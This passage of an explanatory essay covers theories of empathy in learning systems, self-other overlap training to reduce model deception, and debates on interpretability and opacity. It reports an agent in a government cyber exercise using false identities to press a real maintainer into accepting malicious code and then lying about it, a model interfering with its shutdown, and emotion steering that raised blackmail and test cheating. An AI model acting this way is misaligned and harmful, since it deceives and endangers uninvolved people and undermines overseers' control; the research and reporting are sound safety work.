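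The world model saves space by representing an event in much the same way no matter who it happens to. A learner with separate concepts for its own pain and other people's would need about twice the storage and twice the data. So when the learner sees another person in pain, its reward model receives an input that resembles the learner's own pain, and predicts something bad. The learner therefore finds the other person's pain unpleasant, even though all its actual rewards are selfish. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* gives a similar account, in which people's model of others' emotions writes to the same memory address that they read their own emotions from.

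A single unit with two inputs can produce the effect. The first input is 1 when anyone eats chocolate, and the second is 1 only when the eater is the learner. Both weights start at zero, the step size is one half, and the learner gets a reward of 10 for eating chocolate. After the learner's first piece, the error is 10, so both weights rise to 5. The unit now correctly predicts 10 when the learner eats, but it also predicts 5 when Joe eats, although the learner has never received a reward from Joe's chocolate.

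Millidge's theory implies that empathy should be stronger towards those who resemble the learner and common among mammals. He cites evidence for both. People empathise more with members of their own group, and with species more closely related to ours. Rats won't pull a lever for food if doing so gives another rat a painful shock. But these facts would also fit a special mechanism that evolved to make animals help their relatives and allies, so they don't establish that empathy comes from learning alone.

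Millidge accepts a version of the argument from prediction, but he does not claim that understanding is sufficient for concern. He thinks AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly for a fixed goal, would understand people extremely well and feel nothing for them. On his account, concern needs a reward model that has to guess at rewards, and the guess that produces concern is a mistake from the learner's selfish point of view.

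### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for its relevance to AI safety, thinks further learning would quickly correct that mistake. *Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) opens with the example of tofu and feta, which are both foods, look alike, and can be picked up with a fork. An adult who loves feta doesn't therefore love tofu, having tasted both and formed a separate opinion of each.

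Byrnes then compares eating tofu with watching his friend Ahmed eat tofu. When Byrnes eats, he tastes the tofu and feels full, but when Ahmed eats, Byrnes tastes nothing and stays hungry. A good world model has to represent this difference, or Byrnes would expect Ahmed's lunch to fill his own stomach. The reward model can then use the difference, because each time it predicts a reward when Ahmed eats and Byrnes gets none, learning corrects the prediction. Byrnes applies the same reasoning to comfort and happiness.

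The unit that learned about chocolate is corrected in this way when Joe eats a piece. It predicts 5 but no reward arrives, so the error is −5 and the first weight falls to 2.5. When the learner next eats, the unit predicts only 7.5 and gets 10, so both weights rise by 1.25, to 3.75 and 6.25. It again predicts 10 for the learner's own chocolate, but only 3.75 for Joe's. Each further round cuts the prediction for Joe by a quarter. After ten rounds it is below 0.3, and the unit has learned that the reward depends on who is eating.

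Byrnes accepts that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. He also accepts that thinking about Ahmed's happiness and thinking about one's own will always use some of the same neurons, because both involve the concept of happiness. But he denies that this shared concept will keep motivating anyone.

Adults do feel empathy, so on his view something must protect it from correction. In a comment on Millidge's essay, he suggested that the brain may detect when a thought is a simulation of someone else and then withhold the error signal. A machine would not have this protection unless someone built it in or training happened to produce it.

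### Answers to Byrnes

Millidge answers that people do lose some empathy with age and experience, as this reasoning predicts. Where empathy lasts, he thinks the brain checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then supplies a real reward or punishment, which can produce either shared happiness or pleasure at a rival's misfortune. This explanation gives the original mistake a useful role, but it greatly weakens the claim that empathy arises by default, because lasting empathy now depends on an extra mechanism. Millidge agrees that an AI's social behaviour would depend on its reward function and its data.

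Another answer is that some mistakes do too little harm for learning to correct them. Byrnes notes that if a flash in the corner of the eye precedes a punch only 2% of the time, it still makes sense to tense up every time. This may be why people wince when they see a stranger punched in the stomach. But a rat that gives up food to spare another rat makes a real sacrifice, and one commenter on Millidge's essay expected training to remove such sacrifices. So a learner might keep wincing, a form of affective empathy, but lose the willingness to help.

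Other people's welfare may also predict the learner's own. A young animal that depends on its parents eats better when they are healthy, so experience would confirm its positive feelings about them. A commenter proposed this to Byrnes, who objected that people drop childhood habits when circumstances change. For example, he did not drive as a child because it was illegal, but he started without hesitation when he was old enough. The commenter replied that being nice to people, unlike not driving, continues to benefit the person in almost every setting.

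This is probably the best explanation of how a selfish learner could keep treating others well without any special mechanism. But such a learner is like the nurse who stays late only because a supervisor is watching. If a machine no longer needed people's cooperation, its experience would stop reinforcing the habit of treating them well.

Unlike the learner in this debate, language models don't get their rewards from a body of their own. During post-training, developers often reward answers that people find helpful. The model has no chocolate of its own to distinguish from Joe's, so considerate answers may be easier to learn than Byrnes's argument suggests. However, the reward depends on approval, which flattery can also earn. The model's weights also stay fixed in ordinary use, so later disappointments would not remove any concern that survived training.

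### Proposals for building concern in

Wang would rely mainly on educating a machine well. Others want to change what the machine can feel or how it represents people. Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues propose machines with vulnerable bodies, which would have something to lose and could relate to the vulnerability of others. This would supply the aversion to harm that the default argument needs, but it wouldn't extend that aversion to harm suffered by others. For example, a robot that avoids overheating could still learn that a person's fever doesn't raise its own temperature.

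A person evidently doesn't need to have felt pain to react to it in others. *Walking a fine line* describes brain scans by Danziger and colleagues of people born unable to feel pain. Two regions that respond to other people's pain in most observers also responded in them, and some responses were stronger in those who scored higher on a questionnaire about affective empathy. These people have known fear and sadness, though, and the scans don't show whether a machine with no aversions at all could react the same way.

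Byrnes wants researchers to find out which innate drives produce human social behaviour and then give an AI similar ones. He thinks the brain's reward system includes a drive to feel liked and admired, alongside hunger and the avoidance of pain. Programmers could in principle make some drives stronger and others weaker than they are in people. But nobody yet knows how the brain implements these drives, and Byrnes says his own understanding is incomplete. A designer would also not want to copy some human instincts, such as taking pleasure in hearing that a thief got hurt.

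Even reliable empathy might lead to terrible actions. The designer wants the machine to be concerned for people, but a machine that shares their pain may simply want the pain to stop. Byrnes points out that a machine that suffered whenever it saw human suffering could end its own distress by killing everyone painlessly. It could also learn to turn its attention elsewhere, much as the frightened patient's friend might leave the hospital.

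### Training a model to represent itself and others alike

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to train models to have the kind of overlap that Millidge describes. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they concern. In one prompt of a pair, the model intends to steal an item and has to recommend a room to itself, while in the other, Bob intends to steal the item and the model has to recommend a room to him.

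The training program runs the model on both prompts and compares the activations in one layer. If aᵢ is the i-th activation for the prompt about the model, bᵢ the matching one for the prompt about Bob, and n the number of activations, the loss is

L = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)².

For example, if the activations are 2 and 1 for the first prompt and 1 and 3 for the second, the differences are 1 and −2, and the loss is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Gradient descent then adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce this loss, which includes no term for honesty or anyone's welfare.

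The main test was a story in which the model and a burglar named Bob both want to steal an expensive object. Bob asks which room the object is in, and only the model knows. Carauleanu and colleagues counted it as deception if the model recommended the room with a cheap object. The table shows how often three models did so.

| Model | Before training | With a request to be honest | After overlap training |
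|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion weights | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion weights | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

These are large reductions, and the models lost little general ability. The smallest model's score on a general test did not fall, and the larger two models' scores fell by less than half a point out of ten. The smallest model's starting rate seems to depend on details of the test, since an earlier version of the paper gave it as 95.2%.

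The effect partly carried over to new stories. In a treasure hunt, Gemma and CalmeRys went from deceiving Bob almost every time to never doing so, but Mistral still deceived him in 99.7% of cases. In a story about escaping from a locked room, Mistral's deception rate fell from 98.8% to 59.2%, and the larger models' rates fell below 7%.

A model trained in this way might confuse itself with others. For example, when a user wants coffee, a robot might get some for itself instead of bringing it to the user. Carauleanu and colleagues tested for this confusion with a story in which the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is. Two models still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time. The researchers suggest adding a loss term that preserves useful distinctions between self and others.

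It is less clear whether the models became honest in general. A person recommending a room to himself would name the one with the object he wants. Training the model to represent the two prompts similarly therefore teaches it to recommend that room to Bob as well, which in this test is also the truthful answer. The results also provide little evidence about concern, because the truthful answer helps a burglar and nobody tested whether the models cared about the owner of the house.

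In a second experiment, Carauleanu and colleagues used two simple simulated agents. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent has to follow the blue agent. The blue agent was first rewarded for misleading the red agent, and it learned to head for the false landmark first. Further training reduced the difference between the blue agent's activations when the red agent was nearby and when it was out of range, and the blue agent mostly stopped making deceptive detours.

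But an agent whose activations are the same whether or not anyone is nearby ignores others, so it can neither mislead them nor deliberately help them. In this experiment, the overlap may have worked by making the blue agent ignore the red one.

Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their stories and simulations are simple and want to test the method on models trained to hide their intentions. Byrnes's objection also applies to this method, because later training may undo the overlap if the model does better by treating itself and others differently.

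### What ratings of empathic chatbots measure

People often find chatbots more empathic than other people. In a review in the *British Medical Bulletin* in October 2025, 13 of 15 comparisons between chatbots and health professionals favoured the chatbots. Such ratings measure how empathic a reply seems to the person judging it, so the swindler at the hospital might also have scored well.

In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT with prompts based on psychological experiments. Unlike people, it did not avoid expressing empathy for strangers or become reluctant after expressing it many times. They also note that people who confide in chatbots feel as good afterwards as people who confide in a person. These benefits don't depend on whether the chatbot feels anything. A program without feelings can't get tired of expressing empathy, so its lack of feelings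 may even be why it doesn't become reluctant.

*The Anti-Anti Approach* (Inzlicht, 2024) attributes to the neuroscientist Anat Perry the objection that AI can only fake empathy by producing the right words. Inzlicht says the earlier article was mainly a defence against criticisms he considered misguided. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Someone who wants comfort may care only about the words, while someone deciding whether to let a machine act unsupervised needs to know what it will do when being kind means giving something up.

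A model's internal representations can provide evidence that ratings can't. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts such as fear and desperation. Strengthening the representation of desperation made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test and to cheat on programming tasks, so these representations affect its actions as well as its words. The researchers did not conclude that the model feels anything, and their results show that these representations can make behaviour worse. A representation of another person's distress would count as evidence of concern only if it led the model to help when nothing else rewarded helping.

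### The agent and the software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive real people who had no part in the test it was taking. *Incident Report* (2026), published in August by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs, across seven models, of an exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous requests. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

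In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. According to a diagram summarising its reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent planned to post support from a second account a few minutes after its denial, so that the support would look independent.

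The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent's plan to delay the second message depended on what onlookers would infer from the timing, so the agent had at least some of the swindler's skill. It may have learned the trick from descriptions of fraud, but it still used what it knew about people against them.

AISI's August report did not rule out several explanations. The agent may have believed that the maintainers were characters in the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub was "genuinely real", yet it seems to have concluded that the maintainers were part of the test. The task was also very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no intended solution. But agents also behaved this way in some correctly configured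 runs. Nobody had told them not to manipulate people, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with safety training.

Later experiments made the first explanation less convincing. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports further findings that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. AISI told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, and the model still attacked. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* adds that this information did not lower the rate of attacks. The model rarely considered the harm on its own, but when AISI asked, it often acknowledged that going ahead would be harmful and then did it anyway.

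Anthropic also restarted the exercise many times from one point in the original run. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The situation alone therefore doesn't explain the behaviour, which probably comes from a difference in how the models were trained. Anthropic found something similar in another incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public store of Python software. The model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. After Anthropic edited the record to make this less plausible, the model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but still took offensive actions.

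The psychopathic offenders who empathised only when encouraged are an imperfect comparison, because Mythos 5 acknowledged the harm when asked about it but did not stop. It seems to have had the relevant knowledge and given it too little weight, though the acknowledgement may have had no connection to whatever produced the attack. The model may also have doubted what AISI told it, since a test can include the message "this is not a test".

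## Whether people can understand the inside of a learned system

Anthropic's replays showed how often Mythos 5 began its attack on the GitHub project, but not which processes inside the model led to it. Some writers think people will always have this problem with learned systems, because learning itself makes a system opaque.

### The argument from learning to opacity

The argument has four premises:

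1. Nobody wrote the mechanism of a learned system. Training produced it.
2. Training fits the mechanism to surroundings that are vast and irregular.
3. An accurate description of the mechanism has to include those irregularities, so it will be very long.
4. A person can understand only a short description.

If all four are true, no one can accurately understand how a learned system works. *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, presents a similar argument as a dilemma. Training can greatly change a neural network's rules, which makes the network useful but also makes the rules hard to analyse. On this view, more useful systems tend to be more opaque.

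The fact that nobody wrote a mechanism does not prove that people cannot understand it. Nobody designed the human heart, yet physiologists know how it pumps blood. Without a designer's plan, investigators have to study the thing itself. Turing anticipated this difficulty in 1950. He wanted his definition of a machine to allow for one that works even though its engineers cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they used a largely experimental method.

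The premise about irregular surroundings is true of only some things a system learns. The network that learned to add by rotation uses a method that can be written in a few lines of trigonometry. Large networks can be simple too. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes an artificial network of 5,000 units whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers describe the activity of all the units at any moment. A language model has learned regular subjects such as arithmetic, but also a great many separate facts about things like balloons and clowns, and the argument is much more convincing for the facts.

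The premise about short descriptions assumes that one person has to take in the whole description at once. No engineer has every detail of an airliner in mind, but a team of engineers can understand it together because each part affects the others in only a few ways. If a network also divides into parts with few connections between them, people could understand it piece by piece. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks divide like this.

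### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried that people would understand their machines too late. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But he warned that a fast machine may finish its task long before they do, and that criticizing it afterwards can't prevent the damage.

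He compared the operators of such a machine to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but whose nerves don't signal the position of their limbs. These patients can't stand up because they don't know which movement to make. Similarly, an operator may have a switch that stops the machine but not know when to use it.

Wiener's main example was a program at IBM that played checkers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move. A learning program also works out between games which weights would have best distinguished its wins from its losses, and then plays with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours such a program could beat the person who wrote it. He concluded that the designer loses an effective understanding of many of the steps the machine takes to reach its decisions.

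Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the program. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he reports much the same result after 8 or 10 hours of play. He had given the program the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of factors whose correct weights he didn't know.

Samuel nevertheless rejected Wiener's conclusion in a reply that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that "a machine is not a genie" and that, apart from rare malfunctions, it puts out only what people put in. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He held this view for the rest of the dispute. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology neither a myth nor a threat, and Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later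 fear of automation as an "almost paranoid obsession".

Samuel could be right about where the program's weights came from and still not have answered Wiener. The weights followed from the rules he wrote and the games the program played, but he couldn't have said what they were until the program had found them. Turing had already described, in 1950, the mistake of assuming that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Samuel's reply works better against the idea that a machine has a will of its own.

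Wiener's argument is also harder to rebut than the argument from length, because it applies even if a short, accurate description exists, as long as people take longer to find it than the machine takes to act. In October, for example, AISI and Anthropic were still publishing experiments on Mythos 5's July attack.

### Turing's small program

Turing gave what looks like an even stronger example of opacity. Using only 1,000 units of storage, he had programmed the Manchester computer to answer one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict its reply to an untried number.

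Turing was answering the claim that people can't be machines because no complete set of laws governs their behaviour. His program did follow complete laws, but an observer who saw only its replies would not discover them. So the fact that nobody has found such laws for people doesn't show that there are none.

There are about 10¹⁶ possible sixteen-figure numbers. An observer who tried one every two seconds for a thousand years would see about 16 billion replies, fewer than two in every million. Unless the replies followed some pattern, the observer could not use them to predict the rest.

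Someone who had the program could predict any reply by working through the instructions by hand. Turing says in the same paper that one can predict what a machine of this kind will do from a table of its states. His challenge therefore concerns observation from outside, and does not show that people who can inspect a system will fail to understand it. It applies to a customer who can only send questions to a company's language model, but not to the company, which has the weights.

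The program was also tiny and had learned nothing, so a system doesn't need size or training to baffle an outside observer.

### Understanding the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that trained networks have short descriptions. They propose studying a network's architecture, objective and learning rule, which can be stated briefly, and trying to understand how these produce a capable network. Similarly, a biologist can explain why desert animals conserve water without listing their genes. Lillicrap and Kording accept most of the opacity argument but deny that the trained mechanism is the only thing worth understanding.

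Some experiments support this approach. Ye and colleagues traced their transformer's shortcut to its training examples and found how to prevent it, without having to know what each weight did. But a general account of training may miss an important detail. KataGo's developer knew how the program had learned Go but did not know that it misjudged rings of stones.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

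Many interpretability researchers look for circuits, small groups of neurons that account for a particular behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how quickly any method could find circuits. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks of neurons arranged in layers and are also used as components of language models. They call a circuit sufficient for an input if switching off all the other neurons leaves the network's output unchanged.

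For example, suppose an output neuron outputs "yes" when its inputs add up to at least 6, and four neurons contribute 4, 3, 3 and 1. The neuron contributing 4 and either neuron contributing 3 are sufficient for a "yes", and so are the two neurons contributing 3. With four neurons, a researcher can test all 16 subsets. With 100 neurons, there are about 10³⁰ subsets, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

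Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem of finding a small circuit is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. This is true even for networks with few layers. There is also no fast method that always gets close to the smallest circuit. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, since even checking a proposed circuit may take too long.

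Researchers still find circuits by solving easier versions of the problem that are useful. In the example, a program could remove neurons one by one until the answer changes. Removing the 4 leaves a total of 7, and the answer is still "yes". Removing a 3 next leaves 4, which changes the answer, so the program puts the 3 back and reports the circuit 3, 3 and 1. This circuit is sufficient, and the program has identified one neuron that the circuit needs, but the neuron contributing 1 is superfluous.

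Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal and show that a program can find one quickly. They think a popular automatic method, which removes components one at a time, succeeds because it is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would also explain why circuits often contain unnecessary parts and often stop matching the network on inputs that the researchers did not test.

Newer methods reduce the computation needed for the search. For the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), the amount depends on the number of pairs of places in the network that a researcher wants to connect. Ten places make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so the number of pairs grows far more slowly than the number of subsets. If NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, as is usually believed, a method this fast can't find the smallest circuit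 in every case. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims for automatic searches with provable guarantees.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that researchers can also find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour, depending on how they do the analysis. In the example, someone who found only the neurons contributing 4 and 3 might expect removing the 4 to change the answer, but it doesn't, because the other three neurons still add up to 7.

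These results concern the worst case. They imply that every fast method would fail on some networks, but the networks people train may not be among them. Schools manage to produce timetables even though timetabling is also NP-hard. Some of the circuit problems can be translated into a standard logic puzzle for which programmers have good tools. Trained networks may also have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

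The results also don't directly support the premise that an accurate description must be long, because a short one might exist that nobody can find in a reasonable time. This possibility is closer to Wiener's concern. The difficulty lies in the problem, so it would affect an AI system searching for circuits as much as it would affect a person.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure the conflict between short and accurate descriptions of a network. They wanted to prove that a network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. Running the network on every input proves this, but the proof is very long. Someone who understands the network should be able to write a shorter proof, so its length is a measure of understanding.

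Researchers trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the nearly 17 million (64⁴) possible inputs right. All 151 learned essentially the same method, which is also consistent with Lillicrap and Kording's proposal.

The network gives more attention to larger numbers, then copies what it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.44 for each increase of one in the number. If the numbers are 5, 9, 12 and 7, then 12 gets about 41 (3.44³) times as much attention as 9 and about 97% of the total, so the network answers 12.

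Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof that relied on this explanation to different degrees. The table gives rounded figures for four of them. The last column shows how many numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour completely if the proof's assumptions were correct.

| What the proof does | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
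| Runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Treats the network's main parts separately and assumes the worst order of the numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also uses the finding about attention to avoid many cases | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also replaces two parts with simple approximations | 2 million | 28.3% | 8,000 |

The network is the same in every row, but the guarantee gets weaker because a proof must allow for the worst case in everything it leaves unexplained. Suppose a hundred parts of a network each introduce an error of size 1 in a random direction. The errors mostly cancel, usually leaving a total of about 10, but without an explanation of why they cancel, the proof must allow for 100. Gross and colleagues found that such worst-case errors quickly made some guarantees worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't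 build up.

This is the best support I can find in formal work for the premise that an accurate description must be long.

Gross and colleagues found no proof that was both short and tight, even for a one-layer network with one simple task. Among proofs of the same length, those whose simplification fitted the network better guaranteed more, so part of the lost tightness came from imperfect explanations that someone might improve.

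Understanding a network may not require a guarantee about its worst case. "It attends to the largest number and copies it" is a good explanation of these networks, and a person can grasp it in seconds. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might estimate typical behavior instead. They also acknowledge that they studied a toy task and learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs.

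### Tracing circuits in a language model

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, including Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, published a method for tracing the steps a language model takes to respond to a single prompt. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using a much larger set of units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or rhyming words.

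For a given prompt, the method calculates how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the output, and shows these contributions as arrows in a diagram. Researchers remove the weak arrows, group similar features, and then test the diagram by changing features in the original model.

For example, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced the capital of California.

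The method explains only part of what a model does. The researchers reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a companion paper, the largest substitute network, running on its own, chose the same next word as the original model about half the time. For an individual prompt, the researchers add a correction that makes the outputs match, but the correction itself is unexplained. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to some earlier words and not others. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, a person needed several hours to understand the diagram.

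The researchers chose short prompts that they thought they could explain, so explaining a quarter of them does not mean that a quarter of the model's behaviour can be explained. Still, the diagrams count against the strongest version of the opacity argument, because a model trained on a vast and irregular body of text answered the question about Dallas in steps that a person can follow and test.

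Some of the complexity may also come from how developers train networks. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published work on language models they had trained with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. One circuit, which closes a quotation in computer code with the matching mark, was small enough to describe completely. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading system this way soon.

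### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can also learn what a system has learned without knowing how it calculates. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere looked in AlphaZero for chess concepts that human players did not already have. They searched for activation patterns that separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from lines it had evaluated and rejected.

The researchers kept a pattern only if it was both teachable and new. They checked that it was teachable by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They counted it as new if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of games between people.

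Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts. They were never given a description of the concepts in words, but they studied the moves AlphaZero would have played and then attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better than before.

The sample was only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. But the study makes it likely that experts can learn at least part of what a superhuman program has learned. It also suggests that a person can come to understand something by working through well-chosen examples, without a short description of it.

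The grandmasters gained an understanding of chess, but they could not have explained how AlphaZero's network computed its moves, nor predicted which positions it would misjudge. Understanding chess is enough for someone who wants to play better, but certifying a system requires knowing how it works and where it will fail.

### The dispute over the field's aims

By 2025, researchers disagreed about whether to keep trying to reverse-engineer models. In April, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that interpretability should be able to reliably detect most of a model's problems by 2027. In May, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott called trying to reverse-engineer models misguided.

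Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that AI models are complex systems, whose behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. They doubted that anyone could compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation a person can grasp. This is the premise about length again, and they supported it by listing methods that had attracted enthusiasm for years and then produced misleading or disappointing results. They preferred a top-down approach, which studies patterns spread across a whole network that correspond to things like honesty, and uses these patterns to monitor and control the network.

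A terabyte is far too much for a person to read, but this rules out only a complete explanation. The Dallas diagram is a partial explanation, and researchers used it to predict correctly what would happen when they changed the model. The field's record is a better reason for doubt. Researchers can always find some examples they can explain, so a list of successes is weak evidence of how well the methods would work on a case that matters.

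In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had tried to detect harmful requests using features like those in circuit tracing. A much simpler method, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations and flags the request if the sum is high, did better. The team reduced its work on features. In December, Neel Nanda and his DeepMind colleagues announced a wider change, from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to a "pragmatic" approach. They would start from a safety problem, try the simplest method first, and judge success by measurable progress on that problem.

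Nanda's team took this approach to an apparent case of self-preservation, in which a Gemini model interfered in some tests with a mechanism that was about to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and changed the wording of its instructions. When the team made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the model complied. Without tracing any circuits, they concluded that the model had been confused about what it was supposed to do.

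Gao replied within days, defending the more ambitious goal. He argued that understanding the mechanism matters most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might be cooperating only because this suits a hidden plan. He also expected real understanding to carry over better to future systems than a method chosen because it works on present ones. He cited his group's small circuits as evidence of progress.

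The two sides disagree less about what researchers can do now than about which work will prove useful later. Nanda's team left open whether complete understanding is possible, and Gao did not claim that anyone was close to it. The pragmatic approach has better evidence for problems that researchers can already measure. But Gao's argument concerns problems for which nobody has a good measure, so success on measurable ones seems unlikely to settle it.

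### How much transparency is enough

The Blog of the APA mentions the philosopher Maya Krishnan's view that opacity is not a problem if a system serves its purpose well. If a diagnostic program reliably improves patients' health, its users may not need to know how. The post also quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who worries that when such a system fails, its users can't tell whether the fault lies in the program, in the method, or in a change in the world.

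Krishnan's view is reasonable when people use a system under the conditions in which they tested it. A hospital that sees the same kinds of patients every year will soon notice if the program gets worse. KataGo's users also had an excellent record to rely on, but that record included hardly any games with rings.

Researchers investigating a failure after it happens can use slow methods, such as spending hours on one diagram, comparing different wordings, and testing their explanation by changing the model. They need to understand only the processes that produced that failure, and the Dallas and Gemini cases show that this is sometimes possible.

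To stop a failure while it is happening, a person has to meet Wiener's condition and keep up with the machine. The alarm that DeepMind's team tested can keep up because it needs only one weighted sum of activations that the model has already computed. It explains almost nothing, and it may miss kinds of harm that were absent from the examples used to set its weights, but it gives an operator some information about when to use the switch.

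A guarantee that a system will never do a certain thing requires much more, because it has to cover every possible input. Circuits that hold for all inputs are the hardest to find, and short proofs gave weak guarantees even for networks that only had to pick the largest of four numbers. Nobody has such a guarantee for the general behaviour of a large language model.

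## How much a system can know about itself in principle

A learned system might seem to have an advantage over people who study it from outside, because they have to reconstruct what happens inside it, while everything it would need to know is already there. But a complete account of itself also seems impossible, because it would have to include an account of that account, and so on without end. Whether this worry is justified depends on what the system is trying to know.

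### Programs that contain their own text

Suppose a programmer wants a program that prints its own text. The obvious method is to write a print command and put the program's text after it in quotation marks. But the command and the quotation marks are now part of the program, so the quoted text has to include them too, and every correction makes the program longer again. The solution is to use one piece of text twice, as in this instruction:

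> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction will write out the same line. The quoted words describe only the words before them, so there is no infinite regress. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine, and one can be written in every general-purpose programming language.

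The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result in 1938, the recursion theorem. Let Q be any program that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some ordinary input y. Then there is a program p that does to its own text whatever Q would do to it:

p(y) = Q(p, y) for every y.

If Q counts the letters in a program, for example, p outputs its own length.

The proof uses the same trick as the quine. Let fix(f, x) be the text of a program that takes y and runs the two-input program f on x and y. Let n be a program that takes x and y and computes Q(fix(x, x), y), and let p be fix(n, n). Running p on y runs n on n and y, which computes Q(fix(n, n), y). Since fix(n, n) is p, this is Q(p, y).

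In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann designed a machine that builds a copy of itself. It existed only on paper, as a pattern on a grid of cells. Each cell has 29 possible states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. One part of the machine reads a description from a tape and builds whatever the tape describes. Another part copies the tape without interpreting it. The tape describes both parts but not itself, so the machine completes the new machine by giving it a copy of the tape. A living cell also uses its DNA in these two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it before dividing.

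So self-description is possible, and it is easy for a language model, because an engineer can give the model access to the file that contains its weights. It is harder for a network to produce its weights from what it has learned. In 2018, Oscar Chang and Hod Lipson trained a small network to output approximations of its own weights. When they also trained it to recognise handwritten digits, it got worse at reproducing its weights as it got better at recognising digits. In either case, the system has a description of its weights but still lacks an explanation of what they do.

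### The counting limit

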